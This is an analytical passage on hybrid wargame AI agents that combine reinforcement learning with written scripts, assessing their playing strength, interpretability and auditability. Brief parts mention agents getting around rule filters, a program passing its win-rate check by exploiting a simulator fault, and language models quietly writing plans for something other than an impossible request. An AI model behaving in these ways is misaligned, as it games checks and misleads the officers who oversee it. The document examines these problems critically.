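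The hybrid's own scores range from 692 to 13, and it is hard to tell why because each seed changed both the starting positions and the randomness in training. Seed 4 may have produced a badly trained manager, or ten positions in which nobody could do well as Blue. The script's scores give some indication of how much each set of positions favours Blue, since both sides play the same way in those games. Seed 5's positions clearly favoured Blue. But the hybrid's lead over the script still varies from 131 to 735 points, and the researchers would have to train several managers on the same positions to separate the two causes.

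Black and Darken report that every difference was statistically significant, with standard errors of about 3 points or less. Those errors are small because each player played 100,000 games, but the games for each seed used only ten starting positions. For predicting the result with a new seed, there are effectively only five observations. On that basis, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hybrid's lead runs from about 100 to 790 points. The hybrid is probably better under these conditions, but the experiment gives only a rough estimate of its lead.

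The comparison with the fully learned agent is less informative. Black and Darken did not expect that agent to do well on a board of this size, and its scores were still improving when training stopped. It also did not use a better training method that Black had already found, which keeps nearby hexagons in full detail and summarises the rest. On similar 10 × 10 boards, that change alone had raised a learned agent's average score from −1,116 to −620.

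### Ten familiar boards

The evaluation games used the same seeds as training, so each manager played from the ten starting positions it had practised on, and it faced the same opponent. The results show that a manager can learn to beat one script from ten positions, but not that it can handle a new scenario, which a staff would usually need it to do.

Black states in the dissertation that the hybrid had not generalised to new positions and that he had not managed to train a manager that beat the script on them. The 2025 paper omits this and says that the hybrid can adapt to "unforeseen challenges". Both works suggest that longer training might help, which is possible, since the managers were still improving at 10 million steps.

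The unchanging opponent may have helped too. Pass-Agg becomes defensive as soon as its side is weaker, and from then on any unit with no enemy beside it heads for the nearest city. A manager that gains a small lead can therefore learn where Red will go next, which would probably be harder against a human.

Later in the dissertation, Black trained managers on a new starting position in every game. To make the task easier, he gave them a coarser map and 9 areas to choose from instead of 49. He then compared seven learned managers with five scripted ones on new positions, all directing scripted units. The best scripted manager followed readable rules, mainly looking for cities to occupy or hold, and averaged 195 points. The best learned manager averaged 53, and the one trained with the hybrid's reward averaged zero. The learned managers differed from the 49-area version, and having fewer areas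 to choose from may have lowered their scores.

Black also tried a larger hierarchy, in which a commander assigned each manager an area, and each manager assigned its units smaller areas. The boards were 20 × 20, with 9 to 27 units per side, so the scores are not comparable with those above. In the full version, software at each level picked from a collection of learned and scripted models. This version averaged −949 points, while Pass-Agg alone averaged 94. Two versions with learned models at every level did worse, averaging about −1,480 and −1,670.

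Some of the other combinations help to locate the problem:

| Commander | Manager | Units | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Scripted | Pass-Agg | −152 |
| Scripted | Picks from collection | Pass-Agg | −278 |
| Scripted | Scripted | Pick from collection | −921 |
| Picks from collection | Picks from collection | Pick from collection | −949 |

Replacing the scripted manager lowered the score by 126 points, while replacing the units' script lowered it by 769. This fits the idea behind the hybrid, that scripts should handle the units' moves. But even the best three-level version, which used city-seeking scripts throughout, scored only −9, so the hierarchy itself seems to have lowered the score. Black suggests possible causes, including poor decisions at the top that leave the lower levels in situations they never trained for, and settings that he tuned for each part separately but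 not for the whole.

### What the experiment says about trust

Black and Darken say they built the hybrid partly because black-box decisions make reinforcement learning agents hard to trust and interpret, and they conclude that the combination "effectively mitigates the inherent limitations" of each method. They measured success by game score, and watching replays confirmed that the hybrid played better. But they report no test of whether anyone could predict or explain its moves, find a fault in them or decide when to rely on them.

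The dissertation is more cautious. Black writes that hierarchies match how armed forces are organised, and so might make agents easier to explain and easier for experts to validate. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but Black did not test it.

Developers can edit the scripts and the learned manager separately, which is claimed as another benefit, but the manager learned the value of each area while particular scripts controlled the units. If a developer changes the scripts to let weak units retreat, an area that used to lead to heavy losses may become safe, and the manager will keep avoiding that area until retrained. An auditor should therefore want new tests of the whole agent after any edit to the scripts.

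### Auditing one turn

An invented turn shows how much of the hybrid's play an auditor could check. A Blue manager has three units, all inside their old area, and now chooses a new one around a city in the north. Unit 1 is outside the new area, while units 2 and 3 are already inside it. This is what happens next:

| What happens | What decides it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The manager chooses the northern area | The highest of 49 network scores | The weights and the 833 input numbers |
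| Unit 1 moves one hexagon north | A written rule: get closer to the area | The board and the chosen area |
| Unit 2 moves one hexagon towards the city | A written rule: lowest total distance | The board and the chosen area |
| Unit 3 attacks one of two neighbouring enemies | A random draw | The random seed |
| The enemy loses strength | The combat model | The simulator version |

The auditor can check unit 1's move by looking at the map, but checking unit 2's move takes a little arithmetic. Blue has 170 strength points inside the area and Red has 160, so the posture is offensive. The nearest enemy is two hexagons away, and the city is one hexagon beyond it in a straight line. Staying put scores 2 + 3 = 5, and moving one hexagon along the line scores 1 + 2 = 3. No other hexagon scores as low, so the rule requires the move that unit 2 made.

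The rules required Unit 3 to attack but left the choice of enemy to a random draw. To confirm that choice, the auditor has to replay the game from the start with the same random seed, because earlier target choices on both sides also used random draws. Once the target is confirmed, the combat model determines the damage.

The auditor can rerun the network and confirm that the manager followed its scores when it chose the northern area, which scored 212. A neighbouring area scored 209, and one in the centre, where another Blue group was fighting, scored 150. But the auditor can't use the log to explain to a commander why three units went north instead of joining that fight, except by saying that the northern area scored higher.

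An auditor can explain the scripted units' moves, but few commanders would ask why a unit stepped north-east instead of north. Black and Darken describe the learned manager's job as deciding "where to fight, when to mass forces, when to avoid contact", and a commander would expect a staff officer to justify those decisions. A hybrid with the roles reversed, in which written rules chose the areas and a network moved the units, would be easier to defend in a briefing, but Black's results suggest that it would play badly.

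The analyst can still investigate the manager's choice by changing the inputs. If moving the clock from phase 11 to phase 35 makes the centre the best choice, the manager's original choice depended on having time to hold the city. Reward decomposition could show how much of the 212 came from the city, but the parts of the current reward do not simply add up, so the developers would have to change it first.

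### Fewer decisions to question

Even if nobody knows why the hybrid's manager chose an area, the choice has a name that a staff officer understands, such as "the area around the northern city". The officer can look at it on a map, compare it with the alternatives and reject it before the units set off. A fully learned agent gives the officer no such chance to intervene, because its plan exists only as a long series of single moves.

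The gap between the number of unit decisions and the number of manager choices grows with the size of the game. In 40 phases, each side has 20 turns, so a side with nine units makes at most 180 unit decisions. Its three managers make at most 60 choices, and fewer if the units have far to travel. With 300 units, the same 20 turns would contain 6,000 unit decisions. If a hundred managers each chose every five turns, they would make 400 choices, which a small team could review in a day or two.

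A useful veto would have to rule out a location, such as every area that contains the city, because neighbouring areas overlap. Two areas whose centres are side by side share 14 of their 19 hexagons. If an officer rejects only the northern area and the software takes the next-highest score, the units may go to almost the same place. The developers would also have to let an officer recall units on the way, because the current manager cannot choose again until they arrive.

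An experiment could measure whether named areas really help. The simplest version would use one hybrid agent and vary only what people see. Two groups of analysts would review the same games, played on boards new to the agent. One group would see the units' moves. The other would also see the areas and the 49 scores behind each choice. Both would do three tasks:

1. Before each of several turns, give probabilities for where a manager's units will be five turns later.
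2. Look for faults that the researchers have planted in some of the managers, such as never going near the northern city after phase 20.
3. Accept or reject a manager's next step. Atlatl would then play out both possibilities many times, so the researchers would know which decisions led to better scores.

The third task would measure calibrated reliance, at least by Atlatl's scoring. Two more groups could do the same tasks with Black's city-seeking scripted manager instead of the learned one, and with its rules available to read. If seeing the areas helps equally with both managers, the benefit comes from having fewer, named decisions. If analysts do much better with the scripted manager, the difference measures how much the network's opacity reduces their performance. With 30 analysts in each group and three planted faults for each analyst, the experiment could probably detect a rise from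 50 to 70 per cent in the share of faults analysts find when they can see the areas.

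## Other ways to combine learning with rules

In Black's hybrid, a network chooses where groups of units go and scripts move each unit. Researchers have combined learning with rules in at least six other ways. Sometimes a network chooses which rules to follow during the game, and sometimes written rules decide when a learned component may act. The learning can also end before the game begins, and a script then plays the game. An analyst needs to know how an agent divides decisions between learning and rules, because only the decisions made by rules can be checked against a written rule.

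### A network that picks the player

The dissertation also describes a "multi-model" agent, which contains several complete players and picks one of them each time a unit has to move. The largest version has eight. Four are scripts: the Pass-Agg rules, a version that is always defensive (Pass), a version that is always offensive (Agg), and Burt-Plus, which attacks the weakest neighbour first. The other four are networks that Black trained with different rewards. The choice works like this:

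1. Eight forecasting networks, one for each player, receive the current position.
2. Each network predicts the final score if Blue used its player for the rest of the game.
3. The player with the highest forecast moves the unit.
4. For the next unit, the software makes all eight forecasts again.

The best single player averaged 80.3 points over 100,000 games in Atlatl. The eight-player agent averaged 130.5, or 62.6 per cent more. Every game had a new random starting position, so the scores are better evidence of coping with unfamiliar scenarios than the hybrid's results on ten familiar boards. But these games used boards of only five by five hexagons, with two to four units a side.

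| Player | Average score alone | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Burt-Plus (script) | 80.3 | 11.0% |
| Pass (script) | 75.0 | 31.3% |
| Pass-Agg (script) | 69.0 | 7.3% |
| Agg (script) | 43.0 | 26.0% |
| Network trained mainly on the game score | 21.8 | 18.3% |
| Network trained to stay together near cities and gang up on single enemies | −11.5 | 1.3% |
| Network trained only to do damage | −18.2 | 2.9% |
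| Network trained to occupy cities | −103.3 | 1.9% |

The scripts made 75.6 per cent of the moves, but the networks were still useful. A version with only the four scripts averaged 93.8 points, and adding the first two networks in the table raised this to 125.5. The last two made no statistically significant difference. Black suggests that the weak players may be good in a few special positions, but says forecasting errors could also explain why the software sometimes picked those players. To find out which, a researcher could save those positions and play each one out many times, once with the chosen player making the move and once with the runner-up.

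Each forecast assumes that Blue keeps the same player to the end, but the software may switch at the next unit's move, so the forecast game will probably never happen. If the forecasts were perfect, this would do no harm, because the software could always keep its current player and would switch only to one at least as good. The actual forecasts missed the final score by 65 to 80 points on average, partly because some players choose targets at random. Picking the highest of eight forecasts also favours players whose forecasts are too optimistic.

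The forecasts also assume that Red uses Pass-Agg, as it did in every training and evaluation game. All eight forecasts could be wrong against a human Red, and nothing in the log would indicate this.

The design makes auditing easier because an auditor can test its forecasts in the simulation. If the forecast for Pass is 140 points, the auditor can play the position out a thousand times with Pass in charge and see whether the average is near 140. The auditor can also check most individual moves against a script. But the forecasts don't explain why Pass should do better than Agg in that position, and a small change in them can switch a unit from defence to attack.

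Black and Darken write that developers can add players to this agent "without concern for model balance or validation". That may be true of training, since nobody has to retrain the existing players, but it is bad advice for anyone who has to defend a result. A new player takes over some decisions and leaves the old players in positions they would not have reached themselves, so earlier tests of each player do not cover the new combination.

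### A network that picks a script or its settings

Strategy-game researchers often let the learned part choose only among scripts. Goodman and colleagues give examples such as "worker rush" and "build economy" from commercial-style games, and suggest "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar" for wargames. The network has to learn when to use each script, but not the steps inside it. They estimate that this speeds up learning by orders of magnitude but makes the agent less flexible, because it can never do anything the scripts leave out.

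*Combining Strategic Learning and Tactical Search in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) trained a network to choose among scripts in MicroRTS. In a tournament with 60 starting positions for each pairing, the network beat every script and came close to matching Puppet Search, a program that chooses scripts by looking ahead. The network needed only about 3 milliseconds for each decision. When both programs used their remaining time for a separate search for good unit moves, the network's version scored 56.7 per cent against Puppet Search's version. Two equally strong players would quite often produce a margin that large over 60 or even 120 games, so the network's speed is the more convincing result.

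A person can also write the rule that picks the script. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) describes TMA, a hand-written MicroRTS player, as a counterpart to its own learned design. TMA has four scripts, for attacking or defending with either workers or soldiers, and picks one with two yes-or-no decisions. For example, it chooses soldiers once it has barracks or when the enemy is far from its base. In one competition ranking, only two baseline players placed above it. Buyers of a learned selector should therefore ask how much better it plays than a short, readable rule.

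The learned part can also set a number inside a script. Goodman and colleagues mention an aggression setting that determines the odds a unit needs before it attacks. If training settles on 1.4 to 1 and the number stays fixed, the finished agent is an ordinary script. An officer who thinks 1.4 is reckless can change it to 3 and run the game again. If a network instead resets the number every turn, the officer can read each value in the log but not the reason it went from 1.4 to 2.6.

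*Adaptive Command* (2025) uses a language model to adjust the numerical settings of a behaviour tree, which issues the orders in StarCraft II. The model sets them by interpreting a human player's requests and the state of the game. An auditor can check the orders against the tree and its settings, but also needs a record of the player's requests to check whether the settings matched them.

### Learned skills inside a behaviour tree

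A behaviour tree can keep the high-level decisions in writing and leave particular skills to a network. *BVR Gym* (2024), which presents a simulator for long-range air combat, explains the two main kinds of branching. A sequence runs its steps in order until one fails. A fallback tries its options in order until one succeeds. A fighter's tree could be a fallback with three options:

1. If a missile is approaching, evade it.
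2. If the fighter's own missile is in flight, guide it to the target.
3. Engage an enemy.

The first option is a sequence of a check and an action. When no missile is approaching, the check fails, so the sequence fails and the fallback tries the next option.

If a trained network does the evading and the rest is scripted, a reader can predict from the tree when the network will take over, but not what it will do. The tree shows that the fighter will stop guiding its own missile whenever another one approaches. It doesn't show whether the fighter will then dive or turn, or whether it will fly into a neighbouring country's airspace on the way.

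*A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* (2015) described two ways to use learning in a behaviour tree. A learning node can carry out an action, as in the evasion example, or it can choose among branches that people wrote. Choosing among branches has the same strengths and weaknesses as using a network to pick scripts. The paper also proved that an ordinary behaviour tree is a special case of options, the multi-step choices that the hybrid's manager uses.

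*Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* (2025) puts learned skills such as combat, fleeing and hiding into the behavior tree of a shooter-game character. Its baseline is a tree with the same structure that uses scripts for those skills. This is a good comparison for an analyst to copy, because any difference in play comes from the learned skills. Replacing one skill at a time would also show which of them matters.

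Separate skills can have short reward functions. In the first phase of its training, over 6 million steps, the combat skill earned 1 point for each shot that hit and lost 0.01 for each collision with a wall. An auditor can easily see that this reward includes nothing for staying alive. The character's survival therefore depends heavily on the written rule for when to stop fighting and flee. If someone later loosens that rule, the combat skill will control the character in situations it may never have been trained for.

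### Rules that block forbidden actions

Written rules can also act as a filter. The learned agent proposes an action, the rules check it, and the software rejects anything forbidden. Suppose a rule forbids Red to fire within 500 metres of a town, and a Red artillery unit's network scores its options like this:

| Action | Score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell the Blue supply column beside the town | 40 | No |
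| Cross the ford | 31 | Yes |
| Stay where it is | 29 | Yes |

The software blocks the shelling, and the unit crosses the ford instead. The analyst can promise a commander that Red will not fire near a town in any game, as long as the check works and the map marks every town. A run of 300 test games with no fire near a town could not support that promise. But the rule does not explain why Red first chose to shell the column, or why crossing the ford scored higher than staying put.

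The filter can also make the remaining scores misleading. The 31 points forecast for crossing the ford include points from later moves. If the network trained without the rule, some of those points may come from shelling the town from the far bank, which the rule now forbids, so staying put might be the better choice. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the rule in force during training. They also need to check for ways around the rule, because a rule against shelling a town does not stop Red from cutting the only road that brings in food.

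Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, tested a filter for illegal moves by language models, which often break the rules of games. In one chess competition, illegal moves accounted for 78 per cent of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, since replaced. The researchers had the same model write code to check whether a move was legal. The model revised the code over an average of 14.5 rounds, using error reports from trials in the game. During play, if the code rejected a move, the software prompted the model for another, with a warning that the last one was illegal.

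With the finished code, every test move was legal in all 145 games. The filter also improved Flash's play. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with the filter won 56.3 per cent of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2 per cent. The experiment did not test whether the filter made the model's moves easier to understand.

A model wrote the filter, so someone has to check the filter too. The tests covered up to 10,000 moves in each game. Even if every move were an independent test, the upper bound on the rate of illegal moves would be about 0.03 per cent, and it would apply only to positions like those tested. A person should read the code for any rule as important as one about firing near a town.

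### Copying a network into a tree

Another approach is to train a network and then replace it with a model that people can read. The developers record the network's action in many positions and fit a decision tree to the records. The tree consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Blue's reserve is within five hexagons, and the answers lead to an action. Black cites similar work by Zhao and colleagues that turns trained policies into behaviour trees for robots and games.

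A decision tree rarely copies a network's decisions exactly. Zhang and colleagues compared decision trees with their causal graphs, and the trees matched 94.1 per cent of the agent's actions in pole-balancing but only 80.3 per cent in MicroRTS. If mistakes were independent, the pole-balancing tree would match the network for 20 decisions in a row about 30 per cent of the time, and the MicroRTS tree only about 1 per cent of the time.

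Some mismatches between the tree and the network are harmless, because two actions may be equally good. Others lead to positions that the network would have avoided, so the tree has no examples to copy there. A common remedy is to let the tree play, record what the network would do in the positions the tree reaches, and refit the tree with those examples added.

A larger tree can usually copy the network more closely, but it soon becomes too long to read. Each extra question doubles the number of possible paths, and each path is a separate rule:

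| Questions for each decision | Rules in a full tree | Reading time at one rule a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 minutes |
| 7 | 128 | About 2 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 17 hours |
| 15 | 32,768 | About 14 working weeks |

A tree doesn't become unreadable at an exact size. A careful analyst might get through 128 rules before a game, but few would get through 1,024 and still remember how they fit together. The tests in the tree must also mean something to the analyst. The hybrid's manager receives 833 numbers, and a tree of any size is unreadable if it tests whether the 31st number in the ninth layer is above 0.4.

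A tree that is too big to read can still be useful. Even in the largest tree in the table, an analyst has to follow only 15 questions to explain one decision, and an auditor can have a program search all 32,768 rules for any that order fire near a town. But a person can't hold the whole policy in mind and foresee what it will do.

It also matters whether the tree or the network plays the game. If the tree plays, the path through it is the real cause of each move, but any playing strength lost in copying the network makes its play weaker. If the network plays and the tree only describes it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation that would be wrong about one move in five at the MicroRTS rate. Goodman and colleagues note that a "forest" of many trees that vote performs much better than a single tree, but an analyst would have to read all the trees and work out the vote.

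### Scripts written by language models

A language model can write the script directly. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote game-playing programs with comments explaining the strategy. In each round, the model received the rules of the game and either the code or a description of the strongest programs so far, and wrote a new program to beat them. The software tested the new program, and in most versions of the method the model then revised it.

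The researchers tested this on two small games. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the programs faced 43 hand-written opponents. Each player's score was its average winnings minus its loss to the opponent it did worst against, so a high score required winning without being easy to exploit. The best version of the method scored 122, while networks trained by a standard reinforcement learning method scored −532. A different self-trained method from earlier research did better than both, with 149. In a simplified form of poker, the programs scored 45, a near-perfect equilibrium strategy scored 40 and the trained networks scored −45, though there were only three opponents, two of them very simple.

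The best poker program shows what a reader can gain from code. It values a raise as

value = *f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × *c*

where *f* is the estimated probability that the opponent folds and *c* is the expected gain or loss if the opponent calls. Against someone who always folds, *f* approaches 1 and the raise is worth the whole pot, whatever cards the program holds. A reader can predict from the formula that the program will bluff constantly, and it does. The formula also suggests a way to beat it. An opponent could fold for 50 hands and then start calling, and might win several large pots before the estimate of *f* came down. Finding a similar weakness in a trained network could require training an adversary against it.

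Hennes and colleagues base their claim that the programs are interpretable on their own reading of the best ones. They did not ask other people to predict a program's moves or find faults in it.

In another experiment, Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete players for 16 one-player games. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 (since replaced by OpenAI) with its reasoning set to high. But the programs did better than GPT-5.2 in only three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. The GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing. The researchers did not try this for two-player games, which they consider much harder because a player has to reason about the opponent.

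Other researchers have made the scripts easier to write and read by restricting the language. *InnateCoder* (2025) uses a model to write MicroRTS strategies in a small language that has loops but no if-statements. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) has models write behaviour trees that people can read, although some of the actions may call neural networks. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) has a model rewrite its program until the program wins more than 60 per cent of its games. A program that wins by exploiting a fault in the simulator would also pass this test.

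Automatic checks on a script catch only some mistakes. In a wargame, a script that passes them could still send a battalion to the wrong bridge. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026), language models wrote behaviour trees for robots. Before a tree ran, software confirmed that it used only actions the robot had, with permitted settings and control structures. On 60 simulated tasks, the smaller of the two models wrote a valid tree at the first attempt 85 per cent of the time but completed only 50 per cent of the tasks. Giving it templates for common patterns raised these figures to 90 and 83 per cent. The larger model completed 93 per cent of the tasks without templates and 97 per cent with them.

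The researchers also gave the models ten requests that the robot could not carry out. The models refused between five and seven of them, depending on the model and the robot. In most other cases, they wrote a valid tree for something similar. For example, a model asked to call the lift might send the robot there to wait. Similarly, an officer who asks for a plan to deceive Red could get a script that moves some units and waits but does nothing deceptive. Reading the script would reveal this, but Salfity and colleagues left human inspection of the trees to future work.

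If a language model writes a script instead of playing the game live, an auditor can replay the game without the model, even if the company that made the model has withdrawn it. But a readable rule in the script may still contain a number such as 0.37 with no record of where it came from and no human author to ask.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Combining readable rules can produce behaviour that none of them describes. Suppose a unit has two scripts. "Advance" moves it one hexagon towards the nearest enemy, and "stand off" moves it one hexagon away. A third rule picks "stand off" when the enemy is within three hexagons and "advance" otherwise. Each rule looks sensible, but together they make the unit move back and forth between three and four hexagons from a stationary enemy.

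If the unit starts four hexagons from an enemy that is holding its ground, it advances to three, backs off to four, and repeats this until the game ends. Nobody wrote a rule to make the unit pace back and forth, and an analyst looking at a heatmap might report that Blue had chosen to screen the ridge. Requiring the unit to back off to six hexagons before advancing again would only make it pace over a longer distance.

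A developer can find the cause in minutes when there are three rules, but larger combinations are harder. The best rock-paper-scissors program that Hennes and colleagues found combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next throw. It weights each prediction by the fifth power of the predictor's recent score, so a predictor with twice the score of another has 32 times the influence. A reader who understands every predictor may still be unable to say which will prevail on throw 600, because that depends on the previous 599 throws.

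Black's eight-player agent succeeds because of the same kind of interaction. None of its players averages more than 80.3 points alone, but the combined agent scores 130.5. Nobody could have worked out that score by studying the players separately, and a harmful interaction would be just as hard to foresee.

The objection is therefore strongest against claims that the agent is predictable. Readable parts still help explain a strange move afterwards, because a reviewer with a complete log can trace it back to the rules that produced it. But only tests of the whole agent can show in advance how the parts behave together.

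The studies of these six designs mostly measured how well the agents played. In the table, "argued" marks an effect that follows from the design but that these studies did not test on people or in an audit.

| Design | Playing strength | Interpretability | Predictability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network picks a player for each move | Measured: 130.5 points, against 80.3 for the best single player | Argued: scripted moves are readable, the choice of player is not | Argued: worse than one script, because units can switch at any move | Argued: better, because an auditor can test each forecast by playing on |
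| Network picks a script or its settings | Measured: beat every script on its menu | Argued: readable moves, unexplained choices | Argued: better, because the menu is fixed | Argued: better, if the log records each choice and setting |
| Learned skills in a behaviour tree | Tested against an all-scripted tree | Argued: the tree explains when a skill runs, not what it does | Argued: better for timing only | Argued: better, if the log records the active branch |
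| Rules block forbidden actions | Measured: won 56.3% of matches against a larger model | Argued: no improvement | Measured: no illegal moves in tests of 145 games | Argued: better, if the log includes blocked actions |
| Network copied into a tree | Argued: some loss | Measured: the tree matched 80.3% and 94.1% of actions in two tasks. Argued: people can read it only if it is small | Argued: better for small trees | Argued: better, because a program can search every rule |
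| Language model writes a script | Measured: beat trained networks in two small games | Argued, from the researchers' own reading | Argued: better for short scripts, doubtful for large combinations | Argued: better, because replay does not need the model |
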